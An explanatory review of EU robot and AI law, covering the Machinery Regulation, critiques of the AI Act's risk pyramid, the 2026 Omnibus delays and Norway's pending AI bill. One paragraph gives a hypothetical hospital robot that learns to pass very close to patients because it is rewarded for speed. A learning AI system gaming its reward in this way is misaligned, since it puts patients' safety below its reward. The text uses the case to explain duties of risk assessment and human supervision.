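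For someone with chest pain, a wrong answer is equally dangerous in both cases. The test exists because no manufacturer can check its product for every use people will find for it. But it also lets a company avoid the regulation by describing its product modestly, as long as its advertisements are equally modest. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply regardless of the advertising, but they don't require the clinical evidence that a medical device needs.

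### The Machinery Regulation

In 2017 the European Parliament asked for a broad law on robots. Its resolution quoted Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics and covered liability, ethics, care robots and a new EU agency. In *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, Mahler (2024) describes the Machinery Regulation as a "limited and conservative" response, but still thinks legal scholars should study it closely. They had written little about the 2006 directive it replaces, which interested mainly engineers.

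The regulation covers "machinery" and doesn't use the word "robot". Machinery is roughly a set of linked parts, at least one of which moves, with a drive system and a specific application. Most robots fit that description, but the regulation excludes some vehicles and household appliances, and amusement park machines. It refers to "self-evolving behaviour" and "varying levels of autonomy" rather than "artificial intelligence". Mahler approves of this wording because engineers should find the concepts easy to understand and nobody has to settle what counts as AI.

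New provisions deal with autonomous mobile machines, connected equipment and systems that use machine learning for safety functions. Mahler's example is a service robot that finds its own way around a hospital. If it learns by trial and error and is rewarded for fast deliveries, it may discover that passing very close to patients saves time. The manufacturer has to consider this before selling the robot, since the risk assessment must cover how its behaviour is meant to develop later. The robot must not learn to act outside its defined task and movement space, and a human supervisor must be able to monitor it and step in. An independent body has to assess the learning system if it performs a safety function, such as deciding when to brake for a patient, but choosing which ward to visit first probably doesn't count as one.

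The regulation sets safety goals and leaves the technical solutions to manufacturers. If a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard, a detailed technical document written by a standards organization and recognized by the EU, authorities presume that the machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The old directive had over a thousand standards for machinery safety. This approach fits the VIROS hypothesis about soft law, in which legislation sets basic duties and the details are in documents that experts can update. As with ICANN, private organizations write many of the rules that matter in practice. But here elected legislators set the aims, and a manufacturer may choose another solution if it can show that the machine is safe.

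The regulation's biggest gap is that it covers only health and safety. A hospital robot can be safe and still record private conversations or treat patients without dignity. Even the safety protection may be incomplete. Mahler explains in *Navigating the Machinery Regulation* that manufacturers must consider psychological effects on the robot's operator, but that it is unclear whether they must also consider effects on other people, such as patients who find the robot frightening. The VIROS researchers had found a similar weakness in the Medical Device Regulation.

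Manufacturers also have to comply with other laws alongside the regulation. A medical robot may come under the Machinery Regulation, the Medical Device Regulation and the AI Act at the same time, and under the GDPR if it handles personal data. The Machinery Regulation requires data on the robot's safety-related decisions to be stored for a year. The AI Act sets a shorter period for the event logs it requires, and the GDPR allows companies to keep personal data only as long as they need it. If the robot's record of why it braked includes a picture of the patient in front of it, the manufacturer has to work out how long to keep that picture.

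## What "risk-based" means in the EU AI Act, 2021 to 2026

Most explanations of the AI Act start with a pyramid of four risk levels. Digi.no's *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (2026) includes a version from Norway's communications authority. Its top level, "unacceptable risk", covers uses that the EU bans, such as social scoring. "High-risk" systems, for example in recruitment, education and the courts, must meet strict requirements for testing and documentation. "Limited risk" covers chatbots and similar tools, where the main duty is to tell people they are dealing with AI. "Minimal risk" covers spelling checkers, photo filters and AI in games, which face no specific requirements.

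Mahler doubted that the EU had made a systematic risk assessment, though to a risk specialist the levels look like the result of one. Since 2021 he has argued that they mainly serve another purpose.

### The 2021 paper

*Between risk management and proportionality* (Mahler, 2022) examined the European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the Act. Mahler finished the paper that September, long before the final text existed. The word "risk" occurred 344 times in the proposal, excluding the annexes, and many parts of the proposal were risk-based in some sense. But the Commission used the phrase "clearly defined risk-based approach" only for the risk levels that determine which requirements a system has to meet.

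The Commission's approach resembled risk management, in which a manager identifies risks, sorts them by size and treats them, but Mahler found it less rigorous. He therefore asked what problem the risk levels solved. His answer starts with the proposal's very broad definition of AI. A law that imposed the same duties on everything it covered could have treated a spelling checker like a program that screens job applicants. It would have put excessive burdens on developers and held back useful products. The levels avoid this by limiting the heavy duties to a small share of AI systems.

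Their main purpose is therefore legislative proportionality. Mahler called this a paradox, because a "risk-based approach" sounds like a way to manage risk.

A thought experiment supports him. If the EU erased the line between high-risk and other systems and made everyone meet the high-risk requirements, the makers of spelling checkers would do a lot of pointless paperwork, but it's hard to see who would be put directly in more danger. The change would still increase risk indirectly, because inspectors and safety engineers have limited time, and a law covering everything would distract them from the dangerous systems.

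### A bridge between two kinds of law

Mahler returned to the subject at a conference in Trier in 2024, after the EU had adopted the Act. The Trier institute published his paper in August 2025 as a chapter of *Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Rights*, by Raue, von Ungern-Sternberg and colleagues. The research was part of VIROS.

Mahler (2025), in *Risk Narrative*, counted 776 occurrences of "risk" in the enacted Act and its annexes. He considers the Act's concern with risk genuine, but objects that lawmakers used the concept in several ways that don't form a single method.

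This is partly because the concept has to connect two fields of law that have little in common. Product safety law deals with physical harm from things like lifts, toys and machines. Engineers can often use data on past accidents to estimate how likely an injury is and how bad it would be. The Act's definition of risk comes from this tradition, and it works well for a surgical robot that could cut a patient in the wrong place.

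Fundamental rights law protects dignity, privacy and equal treatment. Lawyers in this field usually argue about whether an interference is justified and rarely calculate its probability. The EU chose product safety law as the model for the Act, although it could have written a list of rights and principles, as the Council of Europe did in its 2024 convention on AI. "Risk to fundamental rights" became the link between product safety law and fundamental rights law.

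The contrast is perhaps a little too sharp, because a statistician can measure how often a recruitment program rejects women and men. But someone still has to decide which difference is discrimination, and they can't decide that from accident records.

### Tanks, cars, scooters and bicycles

Mahler then distinguishes risk regulation from risk-based regulation. Risk regulation is any attempt to control or reduce a risk, and the Act as a whole qualifies. In risk-based regulation, the strictness of the rules depends on how risky the regulated activity seems. Sorting AI systems into risk levels is risk-based regulation, but it doesn't by itself make any of them safer.

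The term "risk-based regulation" is also confusing because scholars once used it for agencies' practice of concentrating inspections on the worst cases. Mahler would rather call that risk-based enforcement.

He applies the risk labels to road traffic to show that they are optional. Heavy military tanks pose an "unacceptable risk", so civilians may not drive them. Cars are "high-risk" and need registration and safety checks. Electric scooters are "limited risk", with a few requirements such as parking rules, and bicycles are "minimal risk". The scheme makes sense, but traffic law works well without it. People don't describe leaving a highway as moving from a high-risk zone to a medium-risk one, even though the speed limit falls.

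The example also shows that such a label is a poor guide to how dangerous a particular vehicle is. A bicycle without brakes on a steep hill would still be "minimal risk", even though it is more dangerous than a well-maintained car in a garage.

### Where the pyramid came from

In a 2020 white paper, the Commission distinguished only between "high risk" and other AI. Critics worried that a broad law would burden European developers competing with American and Chinese companies, and lawmakers responded by emphasizing a system of risk levels. Mahler thinks Germany's Data Ethics Commission may have influenced the design of this system. It had already drawn a pyramid with no new rules at the bottom, duties that increased with the risk, and bans at the top.

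The pyramid also resembles a risk matrix, a standard tool of risk management. The matrix is a grid with probability along one side and severity along the other, usually colored from green to red. When the grid is tilted so that its red corner points up, it looks much like the pyramid. Mahler calls the pyramid a kind of "graphical user interface" for the law, a phrase from his earlier work on visualizing legal rules, and he likes that it gives non-specialists a quick idea of how the Act works. It also makes the Act look scientific and modern, which is useful to politicians.

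But a matrix is only as reliable as the estimates behind it. The Commission's impact assessment refers to risk scenarios, but Mahler found no formal risk tables or figures for probability and severity. Article 7 lists criteria for adding uses to the high-risk list, but they don't give outsiders a method for checking a risk level.

Others had made similar complaints. Lilian Edwards argued in 2022 that the categories were political compromises without criteria that outsiders could review. Grozdanovski and De Cooman, in *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights!*, criticized the proposal for neglecting empirical knowledge. Mahler agrees that the categories reflect negotiation and value judgments more than calculation. He considers such judgments legitimate, but a reader would not expect them from the phrase "clearly defined risk-based approach".

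### What the enacted text contains

The four levels are mostly missing from the Act's articles. Mahler found only two explicit risk-based distinctions there: between high-risk AI systems and all other systems, and between general-purpose models with "systemic risk" and those without it. Article 5 prohibits certain practices without classifying them as an "unacceptable risk". Article 50 sets out the transparency duties without a "limited risk" category, and "minimal risk" isn't a legal term in the Act either.

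This matters to a company that uses the pyramid as a guide, because a chatbot that interviews job applicants would need to be on two levels at once. It will have to meet the high-risk requirements, and the applicants must also be told that they are talking to a machine.

General-purpose models fit the pyramid even less well. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its intended purpose, but a large language model has no single purpose. Article 55 requires the providers of models with systemic risk to test them, including with simulated attacks, and to reduce the risks they find. Yet some versions of the pyramid add a grey layer at the bottom for general-purpose models, with arrows to the levels above, so a reader could think these models are the safest.

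The Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model is capable enough to belong in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. This threshold is fairly easy to apply, but it does not measure the probability or severity of harm.

Even specialists still use the four levels. In the next chapter of the Trier volume, Ossmann-Magiera and Markschies write that the regulation "establishes four risk categories", though they add that these don't cover general-purpose models. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, still includes a pyramid, but its top level is now "prohibited" and the level for chatbots refers to transparency, which is closer to the Act's own terms.

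### One system under three articles

At the end of the chapter, Mahler asks what the risk level of a given AI system is, and finds that the Act gives several answers. Suppose a company sells a program that ranks job applicants. (The program is invented, but the three articles are the ones he uses.)

A program that ranks job applicants is high-risk under Article 6 because recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses and ranking people can seriously affect their right to equal treatment.

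Article 9 requires the company to look for problems and reduce them. The company discovers that the program marks down women who have taken parental leave, so it retrains the program and instructs customers to have a recruiter review every rejection. It then judges the residual risk acceptable, as it must before it can sell the program.

A year later, a public authority finds that busy recruiters approve the rejections without reading them. The authority can act under Article 79 if the program "presents a risk", and Mahler points out that there is no defined threshold for this. Under Article 82, it can act even if the program meets all the requirements.

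So the same program is high-risk, has an acceptable risk and presents a risk. The term "serious risk", which comes from a 2019 EU regulation on market surveillance, doesn't clearly match any of the Act's categories. Mahler calls all this a "risk-regulatory cacophony", meaning that several partly inconsistent ideas of risk exist side by side in the Act. Lawmakers assess a type of use in advance, companies assess a particular product, and authorities assess what happens once the product is on the market.

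"Cacophony" seems too strong for some of this. Risk managers routinely distinguish between risk before and after protective measures. An engineer can strengthen a bridge and then call the remaining risk acceptable without contradiction. Articles 6 and 9 fit together in much the same way. The missing threshold in Article 79 and the unclear relation to "serious risk" are better evidence for Mahler's complaint, because they make it hard for a company to predict when an authority will intervene.

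The label "high-risk" can also mislead. A manager who hears it may think a product is dangerous, even though its maker had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Mahler suggests that lawmakers could have used neutral names, such as "regulated AI systems" or "Category A systems". The Machinery Regulation already lists especially hazardous machines without calling them high-risk.

"Category A" is probably the better name, because the Act also regulates chatbots and general-purpose models that are not high-risk. But the name would mean nothing to most people, and Mahler values a law that people can grasp quickly. He commends the attempt to make duties proportionate. He also thinks a risk-based framing can help people understand why the law treats some systems more strictly than others, even when lawmakers have only partly put that framing into practice.

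### Does the reading survive Article 9?

The Act requires many companies to manage risk, which might seem to refute Mahler. Schuett (2024), in *Risk Management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, calls Article 9 the key provision on risk management. It requires providers of high-risk systems to identify and evaluate risks, take measures against them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Mahler's method for contracts has nearly the same steps. But the client in the outsourcing study set a limit on its own losses, whereas a company under Article 9 judges risks to other people.

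How much a company must do to reduce risk was controversial from the start. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the Commission wanted risks reduced "as far as possible" in design and development, and negotiators had to choose between this and a competing approach. The enacted article requires reduction as far as "technically feasible", but the company must still decide what "acceptable" means.

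This objection does not refute Mahler's reading, which concerns how the Act classifies AI systems. He agrees that the Act as a whole regulates risk. The classification of a system determines whether a company must manage its risk under Article 9.

The bans are harder to explain with Mahler's claim about proportionality. If the EU abolished them, people would probably face more social scoring and manipulation, so the bans reduce risk directly. Refusing to take a risk is also a standard way to manage it. Mahler could reply that the prohibitions in Article 5 don't depend on a legal risk level, so they belong to the pyramid and not to the Act's own risk-based distinctions. That is a fair answer for the enacted text, but his 2021 paper included "unacceptable" risk among the levels, and proportionality explains that level much less well than the others.

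In a 2022 article that Mahler cites, Giovanni De Gregorio and Pietro Dunn describe the Act's approach as top-down because lawmakers assigned the risk levels in advance. They contrast it with the GDPR, under which each organization assesses the risks of its own data processing. Their description fits the Act's risk classification well, but Article 9 also leaves much of the risk assessment to companies.

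Ebers, in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, is more critical of the Act's content than Mahler is. He argues that important provisions aren't truly risk-based, partly because lawmakers failed to weigh AI's benefits against its harms. He wants the law to match its label and thinks the EU can achieve this when it implements the Act. (CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, supported his research.) Mahler thinks a different label would have prevented some of the confusion.

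A third group accepts the proportionality logic and tries to make it more exact. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes criteria for adjusting safeguards such as human oversight and cybersecurity to how severe and how uncertain a risk is. Two systems on the high-risk list might then need quite different safeguards. This would answer part of Mahler's criticism, since someone would have to assess each system's actual risk, but companies would be less certain of their obligations.

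### The Act and the Norwegian bill in December 2026

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The requirements for high-risk uses such as recruitment will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. Those for high-risk AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. According to the European Parliament, only one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

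Other parts of the Act already apply. The original bans took effect in February 2025, the rules for general-purpose models in August 2025 and most transparency duties in August 2026. The bans added by the Omnibus followed on 2 December 2026. The EU also moved the Machinery Regulation to a different section of the Act's list of product laws to avoid overlap between the two laws, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains.

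The Parliament said the amendments preserved the Act's "risk-based approach". Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes mostly cosmetic. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only postponed the problem. If she is right, sorting systems into risk levels isn't enough to make the law proportionate, because the duties within a level can still be too heavy.

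Norway has no AI law in force yet. It is outside the EU but takes part in the single market through the European Economic Area (EEA), so the Act must become part of the EEA Agreement before it binds Norway. The government published a draft bill in the summer of 2025 and hoped the law would take effect in late summer 2026. Digi.no reported that it now aims to present a bill to parliament in spring 2027, but the timing depends on negotiations with the EU. *Europe's AI Delay Reaches Norway* (Teige, 2026) reports that on 30 October 2026 the government opened a consultation on the EU's amendments. Norwegian companies already have to follow the Act for systems meant for use in the EU.

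Mahler, signing as acting head of the NRCCL, commented on the draft bill with five other current and former researchers from the University of Oslo. In *Høringssvar* (Arnesen, Baste and colleagues, 2025), they asked the ministry to explain when Norway may adopt stricter rules than the Act. They also disagreed with its view that the bill would be enough to fulfil the Council of Europe's convention on AI. The Act gives some people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision about them, but not when the system is high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product. A patient may therefore have no right under the Act to learn that a medical AI system influenced the treatment. The convention, however, requires states to give people enough information to challenge such decisions.

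The six also objected to some of the Norwegian terms. The draft calls an organization that uses an AI system an *idriftsetter*, roughly "one who puts into operation". In IT contracts, the related word *idriftsetting* usually means the one-time start-up of a system, whereas the Act makes these organizations responsible for as long as they use the system. The researchers considered *bruker* ("user") instead, but worried that people would confuse the organization with the end users.
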